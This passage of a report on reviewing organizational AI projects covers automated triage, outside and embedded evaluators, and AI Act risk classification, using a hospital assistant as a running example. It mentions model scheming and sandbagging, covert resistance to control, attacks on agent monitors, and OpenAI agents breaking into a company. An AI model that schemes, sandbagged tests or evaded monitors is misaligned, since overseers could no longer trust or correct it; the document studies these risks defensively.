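BCG has a good reason for wanting fast lanes. If teams wait weeks for approval of a harmless tool, some will stop asking and use it secretly. A company that lets such tools through quickly can at least keep a list of them and use it to find the affected tools when someone discovers a flaw.

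BCG's upper limit of 15 percent looks low for a company that builds many agents. Mills and colleagues want high-stakes, novel or unproven uses to receive extra attention, "especially those involving agents". At Microsoft, about 30 percent of the generative AI releases assessed in the year to June 2026 were related to agents. If a company with the same mix gave every agent a full review, it would reach about twice BCG's limit from agents alone.

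BCG also expects a smaller share of projects to need full review as companies collect proven safeguards. But a safeguard may seem proven only because nobody has noticed its failures. A hospital might use the same warning message in ten projects before finding out that nurses ignore it.

### Measuring what the software misses

To judge a system that clears projects, an organization would need to know what share of harmful projects the system lets through. A project counts as harmful here if specialists with full information would have stopped it or required important changes.

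A company might have 1,000 AI projects, 50 of them harmful. Its software clears 900 projects, including 10 harmful ones, and refers the other 100 to specialists. The company could truthfully report that almost 99 percent of the cleared projects were fine, even though the software missed a fifth of the harmful ones.

The company could look for these misses by giving a random sample of cleared projects a full review. The experts should not see the software's result first, because they might defer to it. The sample also has to be large. If the experts reviewed 100 of the 900 cleared projects, they would have about a 31 percent chance of finding none of the 10 harmful ones, and could then wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

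A second useful measure is how often experts overturn the software's decisions. It has to include projects the software cleared, because experts who see only the projects it refers to them can count its false alarms but not the cases it misses. A low overturn rate can also mean that busy reviewers are approving whatever the software suggests.

Protti's account includes neither measure. Microsoft's description of its routing mentions quality control but not how often those checks changed a result. If Meta audits its automated decisions as it says it does, it should have at least some of the data.

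Meta has released comparable figures for content moderation, a different system that decides whether posts break its rules. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that, in its latest tests, more advanced AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Meta employees nonetheless complained that the AI often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both claims could be true, since an average can improve while results in some languages get worse. A company that publishes a miss rate for project reviews should therefore give separate figures for security, privacy and each field of use.

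Those figures would be harder to collect than the ones for posts, because a reviewer can judge a post in a minute, while a product's harm may take months to appear. Tests of language models as classifiers, discussed below, can supply only some of the missing evidence.

### Sorting the hospital's assistant

With the right questions, software would send the hospital group's assistant straight to specialists, because it reads health records, books appointments and affects how soon patients get care. Microsoft's examples of a Sensitive Use include systems that prioritize access to healthcare.

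BCG's method would probably lead to a strategic review, because a missed emergency could be fatal and the hospital group has no experience with such a system. Experts would review the technical, business, legal and information security risks. BCG does not list clinical risk, so the group would have to add a clinician. The group should also have staff confirm each booking, since an agent that books without asking is close to BCG's example of a prohibited project.

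Under the process described in Meta's 2025 documents, the hospital's team would instantly get a list of requirements and confirm that it had met them. A clinician would see the project only if the team thought the risks were new or wanted advice.

All of these methods depend on what the team reports, so a project can be under-classified. If the team described the assistant as a tool for tidying an inbox, the project would look much like BCG's meeting assistant and could start without approval. Software could help by comparing the description with the access the team requests. A tool for tidying an inbox doesn't need to change the appointment book, so a request for that access should send the project to a person.

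The team might also build the assistant in steps, starting with message summaries, then adding the ranking and finally the bookings. Each step could look like a small extension of an approved tool. The hospital group should therefore have its software compare every new version with the last one that specialists reviewed in full.

A group with 60 projects a year has little reason to let software clear any of them. One person could spend an hour on each proposal and finish in less than two working weeks. The group also couldn't tell whether automatic clearance was working. If 5 percent of its projects were harmful and the software missed a fifth of those, it would clear about one harmful project every 20 months. That is too few to measure the miss rate, but those projects could still injure patients.

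## Bringing in reviewers from outside the organization

Outside reviewers can help when an organization lacks the right expertise or when its own staff aren't independent of the project. A hospital group with 60 AI projects a year, for example, can have someone read every proposal, but it may employ nobody who knows how to attack an AI agent. An employee who does see the danger may report to the manager who wants the project finished.

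An outside reviewer who supplies missing knowledge won't always be free to object to a project. An organization that only lacks knowledge can hire any qualified specialist, including a contractor who takes instructions from the project team. If its own staff can't object freely, it needs a reviewer the team can't pressure. A contractor who hopes for more work next year may be less free to object than a hospital's own data protection officer, whom management isn't allowed to dismiss for an unwelcome conclusion.

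Insiders can find it hard to object even when nobody threatens them, because people who have built a case for a system's safety tend to notice the evidence that supports it. OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to guard against "self-confirmation." Employees may also tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, according to research cited in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025). Canada advises its departments to choose outside reviewers, and EU law requires outside assessors for some products.

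### Six outsiders examine a safety case

The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming is a rare public account of how such a review works. DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The company reasoned that, to cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

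The six reviewers, whose fields ranged from system safety to AI evaluation, each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time in total. Some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Two members then took one branch of the argument each, checked every step and criticized each other's findings. Two members weighed how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims. The group brainstormed ways the model could cause harm and worked out four of them in detail. The team also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case is inadequate. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe,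 to offset the developer's tendency to look for signs of safety.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that external review found a weakness in DeepMind's central assumption that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. Evidently, someone with access to an important system can do severe harm without stealth if ordinary checks fail.

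The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The tests only weakly supported the claim that Gemini lacked the relevant abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. These findings don't prove that Gemini was dangerous, and the reviewers regard the gaps as typical of the field. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding whether to release the model.

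Reviewers are advised to decide for themselves how the system could cause harm, how much rigor its dangers call for, and which parts of the argument are weakest before they read the developer's answers. A reviewer who begins with the developer's list of hazards will probably check those hazards carefully but may never think of the missing ones. Working alone first also keeps reviewers from simply adopting a colleague's opinion.

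The team's own experience supports the advice. Together, its members' first notes contained many of the concerns that the later analysis developed, and the members with the most relevant experience spotted more of them. The team did not follow up on a few early doubts, including that DeepMind had tested whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. An organization with little money could therefore learn a good deal by asking several experienced people to spend a day reading a plan separately and then compare notes.

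### Six kinds of firm

A compliance review is narrower. It checks whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but not whether the framework is good enough. A company could therefore pass by following a weak framework. Homewood and colleagues consider six kinds of firm that could conduct these reviews. The table lists strengths and gaps typical of each kind, though individual firms differ.

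| Kind of firm | Examples | Strength | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | KPMG, Deloitte | Checking records and procedures | Can't judge a test of a model |
| AI evaluation | METR, Apollo Research | Testing frontier models | Small staff, less practice in formal audits |
| Consulting | McKinsey, Accenture | Understanding how companies work | May also want to sell the client advice |
| AI audit | BABL AI, Holistic AI | Auditing AI products | Less knowledge of extreme risks such as weapons |
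| Security audit | NCC Group, Mandiant | Finding ways to break in | Less used to harm without an attacker |
| Law | Latham & Watkins, Freshfields | Interpreting commitments | Can't run technical tests |

Because of these gaps, a single firm can rarely do the whole job. An accountant can confirm that a developer tested on the promised date whether its model could help with biological weapons, but only someone who knows the field can tell whether the staff ran the test properly. In the cheapest arrangement Homewood and colleagues suggest, one of the four largest accounting firms works alone. A more ambitious one adds an evaluation firm, and the fullest pairs the accountants with experts in the relevant fields. One of the paper's writers worked at METR, which stands to gain from this advice, but the case for combining skills doesn't depend on hiring METR.

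In the fullest version, the developer would also have a review every 12 months and delay certain actions until it complied with its framework in key areas. In the minimal version, the developer would only have to acknowledge publicly that a review had taken place.

Microsoft uses a similar mix of outsiders for testing, working with ten general testing firms and eight specialist bodies. General testers can look for common weaknesses in many products, while a specialist body is worth its cost mainly when a product raises risks in its field. The partners' influence depends less on their number than on what each is allowed to see and whether it can publish an unwelcome result.

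### Working inside the developers

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for some evaluators to work inside the companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, says the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

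In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outsiders employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors for a pilot, each with a separate task. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Reviewer | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks and how far AI speeds up its research | Employee-like | No company veto, but redactions |
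| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models covertly resist control and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, with possible redactions and delays |
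| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the company's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | Possible redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | Internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

All four tasks at OpenAI are alignment reviews of some kind, so they would not replace a hospital's own clinical review.

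OpenAI's assessors have less freedom than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but agrees that the company has not yet kept its word.

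Each outside review has a limited scope. Anthropic gave METR access to its data so that METR could assess how AI affects the company's research. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will study, but METR will set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining safeguards. A fixed scope makes a short review manageable, but reviewers should be able to follow unexpected findings beyond it. Otherwise, the developer can avoid review of its worst problem by excluding it from the scope.

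Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumors, but it weakens one of the main reasons for using outside reviewers, since an employee's private warning may be the best evidence they get. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may still report the refusal and explain how that limits its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement.

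### Confidentiality

In the first large study under Anthropic's terms, redactions kept readers from checking much of the reasoning. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

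Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* because the redacted information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. In a letter with the same date and title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a committee can read a document without publishing it.

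Transluce's agreement already includes a similar provision, under which its complete findings will go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board even where the public version has gaps. Another partial remedy is to let the reviewer judge the redactions. For an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, METR (2026) read the original and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. Readers still had to trust METR, but no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone.

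Developers have good reason to be cautious about sharing secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Attackers also target evaluators. In its August security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and had tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

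Reviewers can reduce the risk of a leak by sharing less among themselves. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename (METR, 2026). A developer can also record which files a reviewer opens, or keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. These precautions cause less trouble than a leak would, and the reviewer still sees most of the evidence.

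### Cost

METR's study at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The developer's staff also spend time on interviews, legal checks and finding documents. Some of this work takes the same time however small the review is, so outside review is relatively expensive for small companies.

A short, narrow review can be productive. METR's *Updates* report that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks on similar work at OpenAI, with similar results. In both cases the reviewers had a specific system to break and already knew how to attack it.

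### Dependence on the client

An outside reviewer can depend on a developer for money, access, future work or friendship. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only powers that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

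Reviewers' financial dependence on developers is the easier part of the problem to reduce. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to refuse a developer's fees.

The consulting firm Accenture has a more complicated interest because it evaluates Anthropic's models and also helps businesses adopt AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. Goodfire's position is also unusual. Mowshowitz compares its present role to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than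 $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Since Gyges wrote, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Social ties evidently didn't prevent that criticism. Telling Anthropic that a valuable model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

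Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave, while METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. METR can embarrass the company by publishing but has no power to stop a release.

### Late arrival

Outside reviews often come after the important decisions have been made. The review of DeepMind's safety case appeared in April 2026, about eleven months after the safety case, so it could improve later safety cases but not the original decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

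Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late to catch some of the worst risks. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, the trouble began well before a final test could have caught it. Such risks can also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't see by testing a finished model from outside.

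Outside evaluators should be more useful if they work inside the developer's organization during training. Besides access, EconoTimes reports, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, stresses expertise and repeatable tests. Without these, bringing in reviewers early may only mean that a bad plan is approved sooner.

### Outside reviewers for the hospital's assistant

The hospital group has clinicians and, if it is in the EU or the UK, a data protection officer whose independence the law protects. It would not need a team of embedded evaluators or an accounting firm, but it probably needs outside help with three jobs.

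An outside security tester should try prompt injection and other attacks on the assistant, unless the hospital's own security staff have experience with AI agents. The tester could do this on a copy of the system that contains invented patient records, without seeing any real ones.

The group should also ask a clinician from another hospital to review the evidence that the assistant recognizes emergencies. Its own doctors and nurses know enough to review it, but some of them may work for the manager who promised to shorten the message queue. An outsider can more easily say that the assistant isn't ready. The group's own clinicians should still take part, because they know how its wards and clinics handle an urgent message.

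The third outsider would be a specialist in AI evaluation, perhaps from a university, who would read the seller's alignment evidence and any public findings from assessors such as METR, then explain which parts apply to the version the hospital is buying. The specialist could also check the hospital's comparison of rankings with and without the daily target, because the hospital's analysts might not know the other ways a model could learn that target.

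If the security tester took ten days, the clinician three and the evaluation specialist five, the group would pay for 18 days of work, whereas the DeepMind review took about 78 days of work. All three reviewers should list the ways the assistant could fail before they read the project team's list, and they should report to the medical director, not to the project manager. The group should get the seller's written permission for the tests before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

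## Whether projects can be sorted correctly before they are built

All five rules depend on how someone first classifies a project. Even an organization that relies on outside reviewers has to decide which projects are worth the fee.

To find out how often first classifications are right, a researcher would have to compare a team's early answers with the finished system and have several experts settle the correct class. The main studies did only parts of this. Some recorded how people used a questionnaire, and others tested software on invented projects. US agencies publish their labels, but little of the evidence behind them. People mostly agree on clear cases but often disagree on borderline ones, and they classify some projects too high and others too low.

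### Practitioners who classify their own systems

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) tested whether employees of one company could apply the risk classes of the EU AI Act to their own projects. The company has more than 100,000 employees and works in many industries. The researchers built a web questionnaire that leads the user to one of the Act's classes or to the result that the Act doesn't apply. Two legal experts checked the questions.

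In the first round, 11 practitioners each classified a real project while at least two researchers watched over a shared screen. The projects included automatic heating controls and software for detecting fights in video from trains. Ten of the practitioners answered a survey afterward, and only five agreed that they felt confident using the tool by themselves. The researchers sometimes explained a question when a participant asked, which may have raised that number.

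In the second round, 67 other employees used the tool alone while it recorded their clicks. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question of whether another EU product law covers the system and requires an outside assessment. The AI Act refers to 20 such laws, and a user may need to know the scope and procedures of several of them to answer correctly.

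Participants were more confident when a system had a clear purpose. They struggled when it could do many things or when its developers hadn't yet decided on its features. At the proposal stage, the hospital group's team would know that it wants the assistant to rank messages, but it might not have decided which parts of the record the assistant will read or whether the assistant will book appointments without asking.

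Schnitzer and colleagues saw several misclassifications, and the causes they describe could make a project's classification too strict or too lenient. Some participants worried about how someone might misuse a system when the question was about its intended use, which can make a harmless project look prohibited. An engineer who knows "safety component" from EU machinery law may apply that law's definition to the AI Act, which defines the term differently, and never notice the mistake. People who were unsure of an answer could also pick one and continue.

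The study measured confidence and behavior more than accuracy. The researchers published no rate of correct classifications, so readers can't tell whether the confident half classified more accurately than the others. The participants also worked without the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Official examples might help, since participants opened examples and definitions more than other kinds of help.

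Only about 9 percent of participants clicked to see an expert's contact details, although in the survey afterward participants rated having an expert available more highly than any other kind of help. Most may not have needed an expert. But an organization that brings in specialists only when a team asks, as Meta planned to do in 2025, should expect few requests, even from teams that have misread a question.

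### Cases that experts could not settle

An earlier 2024 study by Hanif and colleagues did focus on accuracy. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, the researchers turned the Act's classes into a decision tree and tested whether people without legal training could use it to classify AI systems correctly. The study gave early evidence that they could, but the tree was based on a draft of the Act that differs from the final text.

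Specialists also had trouble with the drafts. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, reviewed 106 systems for use in companies. It rated 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40 percent. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The reviewers were right to report their doubts instead of forcing each system into a class. The unclear cases involved areas such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, according to appliedAI, where a wrong answer could do a lot of harm.

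appliedAI took the 106 systems from a library of examples it had assembled in a project with a German ministry, and classified them itself (appliedAI Institute for Europe, *Risk Classification Database*, 2024). Nobody in the review could check the classifications against a finished product or a court's decision.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe has since repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using the final Act. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used a language model to classify 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German startups, and legal experts reviewed the results. They still couldn't classify 69 of the startups, or 11 percent. That is much lower than the earlier 40 percent, though the two samples are too different for a strict comparison.

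Missing details caused much of the remaining doubt. Software that plans employees' shifts may be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, but can easily become high-risk if it also uses employees' characteristics. The institute's reviewers had only the descriptions on the startups' websites. A team with a new idea may have even less information, because it may not have chosen the data yet.

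Of the 559 startups that the reviewers could classify, 25.4 percent had at least one high-risk use. In 2021 the European Commission had expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German startups, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The institute counted each startup by its riskiest use, and the average startup had about four uses, so the share of high-risk uses could be well below a quarter. The reviewers also ignored the Act's exemptions for limited tasks, which would have moved some uses into a lower class.

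### Labels in the US federal inventory

US federal agencies have classified far more projects than any of these researchers, and they have to act on the results. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports that their 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them labeled "high-impact." FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* adds that agencies judged another 110 uses not to be high-impact even though federal policy presumes that they are, or about one for every four that received the label.

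Agencies differ widely in how often they label their AI uses high-impact. Veterans Affairs gave that label to 215 of its 367 uses. The Department of Health and Human Services reported more uses than any other agency, 447, but labeled very few of them high-impact. The gap may partly reflect real differences in their work, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and much of the health department's work is research and administration.

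Other differences are harder to explain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration and Customs Enforcement labeled a use not high-impact whenever its output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labeled such uses high-impact, while noting that the output was not the sole basis. Two offices of the Justice Department also gave opposite labels to what appears to be the same tool, and one label must be wrong if both entries describe the same use. The tool predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has played a part in decisions on early release.

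The dispute centers on the words "principal basis". Under the previous administration, a use needed safeguards if it controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the new test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, said it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI systems usually inform a person who then decides, so it can be hard to say what the principal basis was. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision-making process.

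Friedler's question would probably produce more consistent answers, but it would also cover many more systems. It would include a search tool that an official uses to find an old case file, because AI is then part of the process. If every such tool needed an independent review, reviewers would have less time for a tool that predicts reoffending. An agency could use the broad question to decide which projects a specialist looks at, then have the specialist make the narrower judgment about which ones need full safeguards.

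### Correction or avoidance

Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 uses in the 2025 inventory with entries from 2024. Of those that agencies had previously marked as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained such a label, including some in medical billing and diagnosis. Brookings reports that agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

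The downgraded uses include software that triages threats at FBI field offices. The hospital's assistant does a similar job, so the hospital could reason the same way and conclude that its assistant needs no special review.

Agencies changed more labels around 3 April 2026, the deadline for safeguards on high-impact uses. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system. The Department of Energy removed it from Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Veterans Affairs kept the label on four uses but retired them or moved them back to an earlier stage, so the safeguards no longer applied.

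Some of these changes look like corrections. An assistant for office documents is unlikely to decide anyone's benefits or medical care, so the Department of Energy may have been too cautious at first. A deadline also makes officials read their inventory carefully, which they may not have done before. And if Veterans Affairs stopped using four systems because they weren't ready, the policy worked as intended.

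However, removing a label also saves an agency work, since the system then needs no impact assessment or independent review, and the deadline made that saving immediate. Agencies removed four times as many labels as they added between 2024 and 2025. Which motive was stronger can't be determined from these numbers, because the test had become narrower, so even honest officials would have removed more labels than they added.

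An outsider can't distinguish correction from avoidance without knowing what each tool does and how much staff rely on it, and the inventory often lacks such details. Brookings found that agencies had left out some required information about safeguards for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation. A use labeled not high-impact shouldn't need a waiver, but in one entry the Department of Energy reports a waiver of the independent review for a Los Alamos search tool with that label, according to FedScoop.

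An organization that wants to avoid such doubts could let project teams raise a classification themselves but require someone outside the team to approve any downgrade. Each downgrade would then have a written reason from someone who gains nothing from it.

### Language models as classifiers

Software might apply a definition more consistently than dozens of separate offices. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a medium-sized language model on 339 short descriptions of AI systems. The model could look up relevant articles of the Act before assigning each system to one of four classes. In the table, recall is the share of systems in a class that the model labeled correctly, and precision is the share of its labels for that class that were correct.

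| Class | Descriptions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited-risk | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 29% | 97% |

Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is high only when both are high. For the high-risk class it is

2 × 0.82 × 0.88 / (0.82 + 0.88) ≈ 0.85

The model had a recall of 88 percent for high-risk systems, so it missed about 10 of the 86. Some of those may have ended up in the prohibited class, which would at least attract attention. The model also put about 70 of the 99 harmless systems in a higher class, apparently limited-risk in most cases. This mistake adds fairly little work under the EU Act, where the main requirement for limited-risk systems is to disclose the use of AI. It would add much more in a hospital that sent every limited-risk project to a specialist.

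These scores are hard to apply to real projects because the descriptions were invented. The researchers gave another language model a class for each description, had it write one to fit, and counted that class as the correct answer. A description written to illustrate a class is probably easier to sort than a real proposal. Each one also states the system's purpose, type, data and field of use, which a real team may not know yet or may describe flatteringly.

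Even some of the answers treated as correct are doubtful. Davvetas and colleagues mention a system that manipulates social media posts to influence voters, which could count as either high-risk or prohibited. They checked the descriptions as far as they could, but say legal experts still need to validate them.

An older test shows that a good overall score can hide a serious bias. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 invented 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices, then classified them under the EU Act. Two of the researchers classified the same uses and agreed with GPT-4 on 85 percent. The disagreements, about 21 uses, were all high-risk uses that GPT-4 had classified as low-risk. The researchers counted 80 high-risk uses in total, so GPT-4 under-classified roughly a quarter of them. Many of these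 uses affected vulnerable people, democracy or critical infrastructure.

The researchers also asked nine people with legal backgrounds to rate the uses, with three people rating each use. All three agreed on only 48 percent of the uses. The majority's answer matched GPT-4's in about 93 percent of cases, but the raters had seen GPT-4's classification before giving their own and may have deferred to it. The study is therefore better evidence that legally trained people disagree than that GPT-4 classified the uses correctly.

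Models have improved a great deal since then. For *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked eight AI assistants 110 questions about the AI Act, all written or edited by experts. The best three answered about 90 percent completely correctly. But most of the questions were about the content of the Act, which is easier to look up than the correct class of an unfinished project.

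The assistants did worst on two questions about borderline classifications. One was whether a system is high-risk if it only structures information or removes duplicates for a use on the Act's high-risk list. The other was about systems that look for patterns in past decisions. The assistants usually answered "not necessarily", and the judge, another language model, marked them wrong because the experts wanted a clear no.

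The assistants had good grounds for their answers. The Act's exemption for limited tasks excludes profiling, so removing duplicates could still be high-risk if it involved profiling. Virgolin and colleagues accept that these two failures may partly reflect the experts' preference for a decisive answer. A decisive answer is convenient for a project team, but a sorting system is more useful if it answers "not necessarily" and checks whether the project profiles people.

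A hospital group could run a more realistic test with its own projects. It could keep each team's first description, have the software classify it, and ask two specialists to classify the finished system independently, without seeing the software's answer. The group would soon learn which questions its teams tend to get wrong.

### Unknown answers in Canada

In the 28 May 2026 version of its questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told teams to give unknown answers the lowest score. An older version, with 51 risk questions instead of 65, had the same rule, so the government kept it when it expanded the questionnaire.

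The rule matters most at the start of a project, when teams know least. Suppose a finished system would score 50 of the 169 risk points, or 30 percent, which would put it at Level II, where at least one expert must review it. At the beginning of the design phase, when departments first have to answer, the team hasn't chosen its data and can't answer questions that will later add 10 points. The project therefore scores 40 points, or 24 percent, and falls into Level I, which requires no peer review. A gap of 10 points is plausible because questions about data account for nearly a third of the total.

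The department must complete the questionnaire again before the system goes into production, which should correct the score. But by then the team has built the system without an outside expert. The Government of Canada suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review and starting early enough to fix what the reviewer finds. A department that learns shortly before launch that it needs a reviewer will have to postpone the launch or rush the review.

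Peer reviewers' first task is to confirm the project's level, but they can't catch this mistake early because a Level I project has no peer reviewer. Privacy officials should read the completed questionnaire before the department publishes it, and they may notice missing answers about data. They are less likely to notice that someone has underestimated the harm to a person's health.

Requiring teams to choose the highest score for everything they don't know would also cause problems, because many early ideas would land at Level III or IV and experts would spend their time on projects that no one ever builds. A team could instead calculate the score twice, once with the lowest possible values for the unknown answers and once with the highest. If the unanswered questions in the example were worth up to 20 points, the result would be between 40 and 60 points, or 24 to 36 percent. Since that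 range crosses the boundary between two levels, a specialist should read the proposal and help the team answer the open questions.

### What each mistake costs

An organization that misclassifies a project may require a needless review, which wastes specialists' time and delays a useful tool, or skip a necessary one, which can leave a dangerous flaw in place. How cautious the first classification should be depends on how harmful each mistake is and how often it happens.

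Suppose 6 of the hospital group's 60 yearly projects need a full specialist review. A review takes 40 hours and costs €4,000. Each project that needs a review but doesn't get one has a 10 percent chance of causing a €1 million accident that the review would have prevented, so the expected cost of missing one is €100,000. The figures are invented, and money is a crude measure of injuries to patients. The table compares a cautious way of sorting with a lenient one.

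| | Cautious | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Projects reviewed | 18 | 8 |
| Needless reviews | 12 | 4 |
| Projects missed | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of reviews | €72,000 | €32,000 |
| Expected cost of accidents | €0 | €200,000 |
| Total | €72,000 | €232,000 |

Two-thirds of the cautious group's reviews are needless, which would probably annoy the teams and the reviewers, but the group still comes out €160,000 ahead. The lenient method would be cheaper only if the chance of an accident in a missed project fell below 2 percent, or if each review cost more than €20,000, including the cost of delays. If reviews prevented only half of the accidents, the 10 extra reviews would still save €100,000 and cost €40,000.

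By the same figures, a €4,000 review is worthwhile if the chance that a project needs it is greater than 4 percent, because 4 percent of €100,000 is €4,000. A team that can't rule out a one-in-twenty chance should therefore ask for the review, even if it isn't sure that its project is dangerous.

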